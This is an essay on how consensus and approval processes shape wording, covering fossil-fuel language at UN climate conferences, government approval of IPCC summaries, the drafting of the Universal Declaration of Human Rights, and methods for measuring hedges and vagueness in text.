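| Belém, 2025 | A roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels | A reference to the "UAE Consensus" | Adopted |
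| Antalya, 2026 | Both "transitioning away" and "phase out" | A reference to the 2023 deal that doesn't name fossil fuels | Rejected |

In Glasgow, the sentence on coal grew from 14 words to 80 in three days, according to the drafts in Carbon Brief's *COP26*. Several additions narrowed it. "Unabated" exempted power plants that capture their emissions, and "coal power" left out the coal used in steelmaking, as the law firm CMS's *A role for coal* notes. Oil exporters and the United States asked for the word "inefficient", according to Dialogue Earth's *COP26 what was agreed to at the Glasgow climate talks*. The drafters also changed "accelerate the phasing-out" to "accelerating efforts towards" it, so a government could comply by trying. In the closing meeting, India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, proposed changing "phase-out" to "phasedown".

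That last change caused the most anger, but Carbon Brief considers it largely symbolic because the earlier wording had no deadline either. Even the weakened sentence was the first in a UN climate decision to mention coal. Another part of the agreement became stronger, since earlier drafts only urged governments to improve their climate targets the next year, while the final text "requests" it, a firmer verb in UN usage.

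In Dubai, at least 127 countries backed a fossil fuel phase-out. Saudi Arabia and other OPEC members opposed it, as did a group that included China and India. On December 11, the conference presidency dropped "phase-out" and offered a list of actions that governments "could" take. The EU negotiator Eamon Ryan said "that one word 'could' just kills everything" and threatened to walk out.

Two days later, the presidency replaced "could" with "calls on". This is the weakest verb that UN climate decisions use to request action, but unlike "could", it is a request. The previous draft had aimed for net-zero emissions "by, before, or around 2050", as edie's *COP28 new overnight draft updates wording on fossil fuels and adaptation* records, and the final text set a firmer date of 2050. But the final text dropped a reference to both producing and consuming fossil fuels. It also repeated the Glasgow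 wording on "unabated" coal, still without defining the term.

At the Belém conference in 2025, more than 80 countries wanted a roadmap for carrying out the Dubai decision on fossil fuels. A draft included one until the final hours, according to UN News (2025), but the adopted text refers only to the "UAE Consensus", the decision's official name. The University of Melbourne's *This year's climate talks saw real progress* attributes the roadmap's removal to fierce opposition from countries including Russia, Saudi Arabia and India. Readers who don't know the name wouldn't learn from the Belém reference that it concerns oil or coal.

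The first draft at the Antalya conference was bolder and included clauses that some countries had already rejected. In The Straits Times' *First draft of COP31 deal signals tough negotiations to come* (2026), Chris Bowen, the Australian minister leading the negotiations, said that a text limited to what everyone agreed on would be short. A second draft, three days after the first, didn't mention coal, oil or gas. The Straits Times' *Fossil fuels still missing from latest COP31 draft deal* (2026) reported that the last draft, on November 22, cited the 2023 deal but again didn't name fossil fuels.

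Governments had accepted much the same formula in Belém. In Antalya, the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The conference adopted many narrower decisions but ended without an overall agreement, for the first time since 2009. The comparison with Belém is imperfect because the Antalya draft also promoted carbon capture. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes the EU's refusal to the combination of the formula and the promotion of carbon capture.

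The accounts also differ on who blocked agreement. According to the European Parliament, a small group of oil exporters blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and more than 130 parties refused a text without one. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU instead. They write that many developing countries would have adopted the draft despite its flaws, and that more than 100 did not support the EU's demand for a roadmap. Fewer than 200 parties take part in these talks, so the two counts can't be of opposing sides on the same question. Some governments may have disliked both the draft and the roadmap.

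### What a veto does to wording

A simple model fits most of these outcomes. Put the possible wordings on a scale: 0 for no mention of fossil fuels, 1 for citing the Dubai deal without naming them, 2 for "transitioning away" and 3 for "phase-out". Each government has a ceiling, the strongest wording it will accept, and a floor, the weakest wording it will accept. A text passes only if its strength s satisfies:

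highest floor ≤ s ≤ lowest ceiling

If every floor is 0, the most reluctant government decides how strong the text can be. If that government's ceiling is also 0, the governments can agree only to stay silent. Adding governments can never make agreement easier, because a new member can lower the lowest ceiling or raise the highest floor but can't do the opposite.

In Dubai, the "could" draft fell below some governments' floors, so the presidency had to strengthen it. In Belém, the lowest ceiling was apparently about 1, and everyone put up with 1. In Antalya, the ceiling seems to have stayed there while the EU's floor rose to 2, which left no wording that could pass. (Real negotiations also involve money and other issues, and governments can trade one for another.)

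When one government's minimum demand is more than another will accept, weakening the text cannot produce an agreement. Ambiguous wording still can, because each government judges the text by its own reading. A government that insisted on full withdrawal and one that would accept only partial withdrawal could both vote for "from territories". They still disagreed when someone had to draw a border.

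A cross-group approval score is less strict than a veto because one stubborn rater can't block a text. But the EU's negotiators could insist on a minimum partly because they knew the 2023 wording, and someone rating a single note has no earlier text to compare it with.

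## IPCC summaries: what government approval changes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. Its assessment reports run to thousands of pages, so most readers turn to the Summary for Policymakers, which is about 30 pages long. Scientists draft the summary, and governments approve it line by line. In this process governments bargain over how to describe facts, rather than over what they will do, as they do at climate conferences. Comparing the summary with the full report makes it easier to see whether the approved wording is vaguer than the evidence.

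### Who can change the text

Each assessment has three working groups, which cover physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation (ways to cut emissions). Each group writes its own report and summary, and a synthesis follows. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes the meetings at which governments approve a summary. Staff project the text onto a screen, and delegates propose changes. The report's authors explain the science and say whether a proposed change fits the full report. If delegates can't agree, the objectors and authors meet in a smaller group to look for wording everyone can accept. About 100 governments usually attend, but roughly 30 do most of the talking. In the sixth assessment (2021 to 2023), the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 percent of the recorded interventions.

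Authors have more power in practice than the written rules give them. The IPCC's procedures (2013) state only that lead authors "should be consulted" to make sure the summary matches the report. But according to Hughes, authors judge whether the summary is consistent with the chapters, and they can refuse a change that contradicts them. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without going through the chapters line by line.

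In the Associated Press article *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired the impacts group, compared the process to a pair of valves. Scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only move them out. Field thought this helped explain why IPCC findings "always feel so measured". Governments often ask for additions, but the authors have to find the material in the full report.

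The authors' check for consistency with the report does little to stop governments from weakening a sentence, because a report that supports a strong claim also supports the weaker claims it entails. If emissions rose by 2.2 percent a year according to the report, the sentence "emissions rose" also passes the check. An author can argue for keeping the number, but any government that dislikes it can withhold consent.

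A lone objector faces some pressure to give way, because the IPCC can record its dissent. In 1995, Saudi Arabia objected to a sentence that other delegates had worked out with the authors in a small group, but gave way when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. The threat of being named would work less well against a large bloc.

### The figures that disappeared in Berlin

In April 2014, representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The authors' draft sorted countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) explains that emissions from industrialized countries had begun to flatten in the previous decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly.

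The grouping was sensitive because the UN climate treaty of 1992 uses a different one. Its Annex I lists the countries that counted as industrialized at the time, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets only for countries on that list. South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia are not on it, but an income grouping would put all three among the rich. Governments were also preparing to negotiate new commitments in Paris in 2015. The countries that opposed the income groups said policymakers would use the summary in those talks.

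Both sides had complained beforehand that the draft left things out, and the additions each wanted would have embarrassed the other. Hughes reproduces some of their written comments. One reviewer, whose comment she matches to the position of developed countries, objected that the draft omitted a finding about Asian coal use driving up global emissions. China objected that the draft focused too much on the years 2000 to 2010 and neglected each country's historical emissions per person.

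A small group worked on the problem for three days without solving it, and the material was removed. Hughes counts four deleted figures along with the related paragraphs, while Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, count three figures and ten panels. The approved summary still reported how much global emissions growth had sped up, but it showed far less about where. Emissions grew by 2.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, up from 1.3 percent a year over the previous three decades, as the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, noted at the time.

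This is omission rather than hedging. Scientific doubt had little to do with it, since the authors were confident of the emissions data and kept them in the full report.

In the floors-and-ceilings model of conference texts, no government's floor was high enough to keep the figures in. Each bloc would have welcomed some version of them, but both could accept a text without them.

In three *Science* articles that July, researchers who helped write the report disagreed about how much this mattered. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi were the most pessimistic. Victor complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed were robust. He told National Geographic (2014) that bodies requiring consensus "are very bad at handling politically difficult topics" and that he saw no way to fix this. He suggested that the public look more to national assessments.

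Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha thought "government overreach" was too simple a description. SEI's *Political implications of data presentation* summarizes their argument that shielding the summary from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy, and that approval gives governments a stake in it that they don't have in the full report. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more and to start earlier.

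Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Edenhofer thought the approved summary remained scientifically credible because its authors had kept it consistent with the full report. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* also notes that deletions from the summary don't change the chapters or the longer Technical Summary.

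Edenhofer is right about consistency, but a summary can be consistent with a report and still omit one of its main findings. Dubash and his co-authors have a better defense, which is that no way of grouping countries is neutral. That seems like a reason to show two groupings rather than none, although three days of talks evidently failed to produce a version that everyone would accept. The full report kept the figures, but that helps only a little, because Hughes found that authors expect almost nobody except reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter.

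The summary's section on international cooperation also shrank, from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, who helped draft it, wrote afterwards that governments treated any text inconsistent with their negotiating positions as unacceptable.

### Drafts against approved summaries

Berlin was not typical. Mach and colleagues compared the drafts that governments received with the approved texts of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments (2007 and 2013 to 2014). All eight got longer, by between 17 and 53 percent. Even the Berlin summary grew by 27 percent, with about one word deleted for every three added. The passages that governments argued over most usually grew as well:

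| Passage | Words in draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|
| Observed warming (science, 2013) | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent pause in warming (science, 2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions (science, 2013) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts (impacts, 2014) | 113 | 259 |
| Box on dangerous climate change (impacts, 2014) | 445 | 593 |
| International cooperation (mitigation, 2014) | 677 | 233 |
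| Box on dangerous climate change (synthesis, 2014) | 156 | 0 |

Governments mostly negotiated by adding words, and they cut heavily when talks broke down. Extra words can make a text more informative or bury its point. The approved passage on economic impacts, for example, puts the losses from about 2°C of additional warming at 0.2 to 2 percent of income. It also calls such estimates incomplete and states that losses are more likely than not to exceed this range.

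The researchers also coded the reasons for all 886 changes to the 2014 impacts summary. The summary's authors made 598 of these before the meeting, in response to written comments, and 288 during it. Adjusting how strongly a claim was qualified accounted for only 6 percent of the purposes coded for changes at the meeting, compared with 5 percent beforehand. Adding examples and making the text more relevant to policy were each more than twice as common. The wording became more concrete in five of the eight summaries and more abstract in the other three.

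This is decent evidence against the idea that governments spend these meetings inserting hedges. But the 6 percent doesn't show whether the qualifications got stronger or weaker, and the detailed coding covers one summary, from a calmer meeting than Berlin. One of the researchers is Field, whose own working group produced that summary. He has called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*

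Hai (2021), in *Scientific Consensus and International Climate Cooperation*, counted how often governments intervened on the draft statements of the fifth assessment:

| Working group | Statements | Drew an intervention | Ended in compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 81 | 28 (35%) | 17 |
| Impacts | 81 | 66 (81%) | 25 |
| Mitigation | 95 | 72 (76%) | 37 |

In the remaining cases, the government that intervened either got what it wanted or got nothing. Governments left most of the physical science alone but contested most of the material on impacts and mitigation. Political pressure could explain this, since those subjects bear more directly on who should pay, but so could honest doubt, since the evidence on them is weaker.

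Compromise wording can also be specific. One draft sentence warned that some ecosystems may be at risk of "abrupt and drastic changes". Canada asked to remove "drastic", Austria suggested "transformational" and Australia "far-reaching", while Norway pointed out that the physical science report used "abrupt" and "irreversible". The approved sentence has "abrupt and irreversible", which is more specific than the draft wording.

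The comparison by Mach and colleagues stops in 2014. In the sixth assessment, the mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use. She also found seven recorded requests by Saudi Arabia to add "unabated" to sentences about emissions, a word that also narrowed the Glasgow decision on coal. At the approval of the synthesis summary in 2023, Finland proposed a line naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to a journalist's account in EcoWatch, *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. These episodes don't show how often governments got the changes they wanted.

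### What "likely" means

IPCC reports define their hedges. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "likely" at least 66 percent. "About as likely as not" means between 33 and 66 percent. When authors can't give a probability, they state their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

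The definitions make it easy to see when someone has weakened a claim. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, for instance by dropping "very". "Likely" would still have been true, but it would have allowed up to a 34 percent chance of error instead of 10 percent. The approved summary kept "very likely". But at the impacts meeting that year, Chinese and Saudi objections lowered the stated certainty of another finding, and an author reportedly walked out.

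Ordinary readers don't interpret the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC defines them. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. In all the samples, people tended to give answers closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought answers closer to the official meaning and made them more similar across languages.

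In an earlier American experiment, *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2012), Budescu, Por and Broomell found that people's readings also varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Each side can therefore read even a defined term in its own way, as it would an ambiguous one, although nobody chose the term for that purpose. Numbers helped people across the political spectrum interpret the terms.

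Stating a number doesn't guarantee that people will absorb it. The sixth assessment included a date by which global emissions would have to peak to limit warming to 1.5°C, but *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that both groups thought there was more time.

### Scientists' own caution

Some of the restraint in the summaries comes from scientists. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama", meaning that their mistakes tend to make the future look less alarming than it turns out to be. They compare past predictions with later observations and find more underestimates than overestimates. They suggest this is partly because scientific norms favor restraint and skepticism, which may lead scientists to find dramatic claims less credible.

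Sea level is one of their main examples. In 2007, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC didn't think it understood that process well enough to put a number on it. The projection is specific, and the summary states what it excludes. But a reader who remembered only "59 centimeters" would have mistaken it for an upper limit.

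Least drama is a claim about the direction of errors, which is different from vagueness because a scientist can be both overcautious and precise. Some errors also go the other way. The 2007 impacts report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, though in a chapter and not in the summary.

In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted the defined terms for confidence and likelihood in the full 2013 report on physical science. The average confidence level was "medium" and the average likelihood was "likely" (or its opposite, "unlikely"), which they call remarkably conservative. Governments don't approve the full report line by line, so the approval meeting can't have produced its tone.

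A report mostly about unsettled questions should average "medium" even if every rating is right, so the averages alone don't show that the scientists were too cautious. A better test would be how often "likely" claims come true. If nearly all of them did, the scientists could have used stronger words.

Comparing the draft summary with the approved one shows the caution added during government review, but not how much of the caution already in the chapters was written with governments in mind. Governments also comment on the full report, and authors who expect a fight may soften a sentence in advance. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues list exposure to politically motivated debate among the causes of the full report's cautious tone.

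Expecting opposition can also make authors prepare better. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2021) examines how the 2013 report came to include a carbon budget, a limit on the total carbon dioxide that people can emit for a given amount of warming. The chapter's authors had heard that some governments disliked the idea, so they made sure they had support for each sentence about it. At the approval meeting, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, which was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved.

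### Strong claims that governments approved

Those governments eventually approved a very specific carbon budget. To make it likely that warming stays below 2°C, total emissions since the late nineteenth century have to stay below roughly 790 billion tonnes of carbon, after allowing for other greenhouse gases. People had already emitted about 515 billion tonnes by 2011, which left about 275 billion.

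It may have stayed in the summary, unlike the income groups, because it is a global total. It implies that the world has to stop burning fossil fuels at some point, but it doesn't specify which country has to stop first. Governments seem to accept alarming figures more easily than figures that single them out.

The summary that governments approved in 2023 follows the same pattern. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), it opens by stating that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming", which had reached 1.1°C. The next sentence attributes rising emissions to "unsustainable energy use", land use, lifestyles and patterns of consumption, without mentioning coal, oil or gas. But the summary later says that existing fossil fuel infrastructure, without additional abatement, would emit more carbon dioxide than the remaining budget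 for 1.5°C allows. Governments approved that statement by consensus, although oil exporters would have had little reason to propose it.

Approval also makes such claims harder for governments to disown. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* quotes Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, telling a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". It is more awkward for a delegate to dismiss a sentence that their own government accepted than to dismiss an outside scientist's estimate as one opinion. De Pryck adds that seeking governments' ownership can backfire when they make a report less useful for policy.

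This ownership has no legal force. In 2018, two months after governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at that year's climate conference.

Governments can also limit a report's influence by delaying it. At a meeting in China in February 2025, a large group of countries wanted the reports of the seventh assessment, now under way, finished by the end of 2028, in time for the UN's next review of progress on climate targets. Others, including China, wanted longer, saying a tight schedule would make it harder for developing countries to take part. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*, the session ran more than 30 hours over without a decision, and many of the smallest delegations had to leave before the end.

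## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the case for leaving things unspecified

When governments remove a finding from a climate summary, its readers lose information, but leaving things out can also be a sensible way to reach an agreement. Defenders of the practice often cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on December 10, 1948, with 48 votes in favor, none against and eight abstentions. Its 30 articles list rights such as free speech, a fair trial and education, with almost no explanation of why people have them.

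### A list without a "why"

Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose 18 members prepared the Declaration. They included the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik, who was a Christian; the Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang, who drew on Confucian thought; and a delegate from the officially atheist Soviet Union.

An early version of Article 1 described people as endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience, and Brazil wanted to add that God had created them in his image. Chang, the Chinese delegate, replied that China had its own traditions but wasn't asking to put them in the text, and he hoped others would show the same restraint. The adopted wording, that people "are endowed with reason and conscience", leaves out both phrases, so Catholics and atheists can accept it while disagreeing about whether reason and conscience came from God or evolution.

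Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, gave the best-known description of this kind of agreement. In *Man and the State* (1951), he recalled a meeting where someone was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. In the Catholic Herald's version, those people replied, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why."

Maritain was describing a meeting of the French national commission for UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, though people often retell this as a story about the Declaration's drafters. Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* sets it in a drafting session. The historian Samuel Moyn, in *On the champions of human rights*, says Maritain wasn't directly involved in making the Declaration. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos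 redactores nucleares*, finds that he appears only briefly in the drafting.

UNESCO did try to supply the missing philosophy. In The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), the anthropologist Mark Goodale describes how it sent between 150 and 170 surveys to thinkers and institutions in the spring of 1947 and got about sixty replies. That December, the Commission voted 8 to 4 not to pass UNESCO's report on to governments or use it in the drafting. Most members apparently hadn't known about the survey. (UNESCO saw it differently: in a United Nations document, it describes continuous contact with the UN's human rights staff.)

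The respondents also agreed less than Maritain's story suggests. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought critics had already destroyed the theory of natural rights. Herbert Read, a British poet and art historian, doubted that universal rights existed.

Maritain's argument doesn't depend on who was in the room, though. The philosopher Vittorio Possenti explains it in an interview in *Metaphysics of Human Rights* (Di Donato and Grimi, 2019). People need justifications, because they want to consent only to what they believe is true. But justifications can't produce agreement, because they come from traditions that contradict each other. A Christian and a rationalist can still accept the same rights and act on them together. Maritain added that it matters a great deal which of the two is right, but he didn't think they had to settle that first.

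### How much the Declaration rules out

Leaving out the reasons did not make every article vague. Some are very definite about what governments must do, while others leave most of the hard decisions for later:

| Article | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nobody may hold slaves | Very little |
| 26 | Elementary education must be free and compulsory | How many years count as elementary |
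| 17 | Nobody may take another's property "arbitrarily" | Which seizures are arbitrary |
| 25 | Everyone has a right to an "adequate" standard of living | How much is adequate, and who pays |
| 3 | Everyone has a right to life | Whether states may execute people, and whether the right begins before birth |

The gaps in Article 3 were deliberate. The Soviet Union wanted to rule out the death penalty in peacetime and Lebanon wanted to protect life from conception, and the final text does neither. Article 14 got weaker during the drafting. An earlier version gave people a right to seek asylum from persecution and "be granted" it. The final one gives them a right "to seek and to enjoy" asylum, which doesn't oblige any particular country to let them in.

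The eight abstentions are decent evidence that the Declaration still ruled some things out. South Africa, which was beginning to establish apartheid, had reason to dislike a text that forbade racial distinctions in rights. Saudi Arabia objected to the freedom to change one's religion in Article 18. The other six abstentions came from communist states. If the General Assembly had needed everyone's consent, as UN climate conferences do, any of the eight governments could have demanded weaker wording. Because the Declaration needed only a majority, the drafters could keep the clause on changing religion without Saudi Arabia's vote.

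### Agreeing on the case or on the principle

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) explains how people can agree without sharing a theory. He writes mostly about judges. Suppose two judges think a city must allow a protest march. One believes free speech is part of personal autonomy, and the other cares about it only because democracy needs criticism. They can still agree on a narrow reason for the result, such as that the city allowed similar marches before. Sunstein says that when people disagree about an abstraction, they often do better to move to something more particular.

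Conversely, people can agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about what it requires. Everyone on a committee may support "equality under the law" but disagree about whether it permits affirmative action. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) considers this kind of agreement crucial for writing constitutions, and agreement on particular practices crucial for living under them. The Declaration contains both kinds. Article 4 is almost entirely about what to do, while Article 25 states a goal and leaves the details to others.

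The standard example of agreement on particulars is a US bioethics commission. Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis so they could study the disease. Albert Jonsen was one of its 11 commissioners, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked for it. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they recall that the commissioners, who had very different religious and professional backgrounds, mostly agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable but disagreed about why.

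Their conclusions were specific. For example, under the federal rules that followed the commission's report on children, a study that carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit must normally meet several conditions, including that the risk is only a minor increase over minimal and that the study is likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's condition. A hospital can reject a study under these rules.

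This account comes from two participants who were arguing for casuistry, or moral reasoning from cases. Gaffney's review of *The Abuse of Casuistry* traces the book to their work on the project, and Luna, in *Reflexiones sobre los casos y la casuística en bioética*, credits them with reviving casuistry, which had been in disrepute since Pascal attacked it in the seventeenth century. The commission also agreed on some principles. Its *Belmont Report* (1978) names respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Tom Beauchamp, who defends an approach to ethics that starts from principles, says the commission "struggled with principles" for years. The commission is therefore a good example of people agreeing on cases without a shared theory, but it doesn't prove that they could have agreed without any principles.

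The entailment argument helps explain why leaving out reasons is different from leaving out the answer. "Allow this study because it will do more good than harm" entails "allow this study", so dropping the reason can only make the claim easier to accept. Suppose one group of commissioners reasons from welfare and another from individual rights, and give the claims these invented levels of confidence:

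| Claim | Welfare group | Rights group | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the study because it will do more good than harm | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Allow the study | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Either allow the study or don't | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dropping the reason raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, and the researchers still learn whether they may go ahead. Dropping the decision too adds only 0.1. In the minimum wage example, by contrast, the two groups disagreed about the answer, so a writer could get a high score only by leaving it out. A text can therefore be completely specific without any theory, and a low score for philosophical depth doesn't mean it is evasive.

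### What people gain from leaving reasons out

Sunstein defends this silence partly as a form of respect. A court can rule against a religious group on narrow grounds, without announcing that the group's whole view of human life is mistaken. Such an announcement would be a much greater loss to the group than losing the case. Narrow rulings also help keep a society stable, because the losers have less reason to reject the court and can hope to win next time.

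A court with hundreds of cases also doesn't have time to work out a complete theory of free speech before it rules on a march, and most judges aren't philosophers. Even if they had a theory, it might be wrong. When a new case reveals something a court missed, the court has less to undo if it ruled only on the case in front of it than if it committed to a grand theory.

I find the argument from time the most convincing of these because it applies even to people who like and trust each other. The argument from respect is weaker than it looks, because someone who loses a case may reasonably want to know why, and a court that hides its real reasons to spare their feelings shows them little respect.

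### When the disagreement comes back

A shared text can postpone a dispute without ending it. The Declaration wasn't binding, and governments took until 1966 to agree on two binding treaties, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights. The United States ratified only the first and China only the second. Possenti thinks practical agreement on rights has weakened since Maritain's day, partly because libertarian and Christian interpretations have moved apart and partly because biotechnology raises questions that the drafters never considered.

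An agreement without reasons is hard to extend to new cases, because people need the reasons to judge what else it covers. Suppose the commissioners all oppose a risky experiment on patients who haven't consented. A researcher then wants to study old medical records, also without consent, in a way that can't hurt anyone. Commissioners who objected to the risk will allow the study, but those who objected to the lack of consent may not. They really did agree about the experiment, but that agreement doesn't settle whether the researcher can use the records.

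The agreement may also have been shallower than it seemed. If "freedom" means absence of state interference to one delegate and freedom from poverty to another, they have agreed only on the word, and each can accuse the other of breaking the agreement. Constructive ambiguity in diplomacy has the same problem. The risk is much greater for abstract agreements than for specific ones, since a promise of free elementary education is hard to read in two opposite ways.

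Leaving a question out of a document can favor those who benefit from the status quo. Several of the governments that voted for the Declaration in 1948 ruled colonies. Article 2 extends its rights to people in territories that don't govern themselves, but no article gives those people a right to independence. By the time governments finished the two treaties of 1966, dozens of colonies had become states, and both treaties open with the right of peoples to self-determination.

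Agreement on particular cases has a similar weakness, because people who reason from accepted practice can repeat its mistakes. In 1969, a panel made up mostly of doctors reviewed the Tuskegee study and, with little dissent, recommended continuing it. Sunstein accepts that agreements can be unjust and that some cases can't be decided well without more theory. Groups with opposed views may catch more of these mistakes than a panel of colleagues would, but only if someone taking part speaks for the people who would be harmed.

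### Joint decisions and factual questions

Sunstein's defense applies to people who have to decide something together. The commissioners had to permit a study or forbid it, and waiting for a shared moral theory would have meant never deciding. Someone who asks whether California's wage law reduced employment isn't asking two camps to make a decision. Respect for both camps is a reason to avoid insulting them, but it doesn't change how accurate an estimate of job losses is. A writer who hasn't had time to read the studies can be excused, as long as the writer admits it.

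People can agree on a fact without agreeing on its explanation. Two economists might both think the law cut employment by about 2 percent, although one blames higher menu prices and the other blames ordering kiosks. They could both answer "Employment fell by about 2 percent" if asked whether jobs disappeared, but they would be dodging the question if they gave the same answer when asked why.

Leaving out evidence is harder to justify than leaving out moral theory. Once a government adopts a rule on medical research, hospitals have to follow it whether or not they accept the reasons for it. But nobody has to believe a fact-check, so a reader who distrusts its writer needs to see the source, even if naming it lowers approval somewhat.

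Approval from different groups is evidence that a claim is accurate only if the groups could have disagreed about it. If two economists with rival theories both estimate a law's effect on employment at 2 percent, their agreement is evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the theories could have given different answers. Both would also accept that the law "had some effect on employment", but we learn almost nothing from that agreement.

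Many political questions mix facts with values. Whether the wage law was worth it depends on how many jobs it eliminated and on how to weigh those losses against higher pay for everyone else. A writer can reasonably report the estimates of job losses and leave the weighing to the reader. A city council could go further and make a specific decision, such as reviewing the wage every two years, without agreeing on either point.

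The distinction isn't always this clear. In the Berlin dispute over the IPCC's income groups, even showing whose emissions had grown suggested who should pay to cut them.

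## Measuring hedges, vagueness and missing specifics

Anyone with the drafts of a treaty or a climate summary can see what the negotiators took out. A fact-check or chatbot answer usually comes without an earlier draft, so researchers have to judge how vague it is from the text alone. They can count its hedges, estimate how much it rules out, look for missing facts, or ask whether it answers the question at all. These methods can give very different results. Take two answers to someone who asks whether California's wage law cost jobs:

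- "Fast-food employment probably changed by somewhere between a 3.5 percent loss and a 2 percent gain. Researchers disagree about where in that range."
- "The law had an impact on the fast-food labor market. Pay went up by about 7 percent."

The range answer fairly summarizes the research on jobs. The pay answer is true, but it leaves the question about jobs unanswered.

### Counting hedges

The simplest hedge detector is a list of words such as "may", "possibly" and "suggest". It would flag "probably" in the range answer but flag nothing in the pay answer.

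Much of the later work on hedge detection uses data from a 2010 competition. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes how 23 teams built programs to find uncertain language. Human annotators had marked the uncertain sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. In the biology papers, they looked for cues such as "may", "likely" and "or". On Wikipedia, they looked for weasel words, which seem to convey something important but are vague or evasive, as in "some people claim". References to unnamed groups can count as weasels, so "researchers disagree" might count as a second cue in the range answer.

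The organizers scored each program by its F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged sentences that the annotators had also marked) and R is recall (the share of marked sentences that the program found). The best program scored 86.4 out of 100 on biology but 60.2 on Wikipedia, where it missed almost half of the uncertain sentences. Farkas and colleagues suggest that biologists hedge in fairly simple patterns, while weasel words are more varied. In *You should probably read this*, Katerenchuk (2024) reports a new top score on the Wikipedia data from a neural network that also uses each word's part of speech.

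A detector also has to identify which words a hedge applies to. "Employment may have fallen, but pay rose by 7 percent" is uncertain only about employment, but a program that labels whole sentences would mark all of it as uncertain. The competition had a separate task for identifying the words a hedge covers, and the best F1 was 57.3.

Word lists produce many errors because the words on them are not always hedges. "Restaurants may raise their prices" can be about permission, and in "May 2024" the word is a month. "About" is a hedge in "about 7 percent" but not in "disagree about". Human annotators make similar mistakes. Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell (2022), in *You might think about slightly revising the title*, studied teenagers who tutored each other in algebra. Earlier annotators had marked virtually every clause containing "just" or "would" as a hedge, including "I would kill you!"

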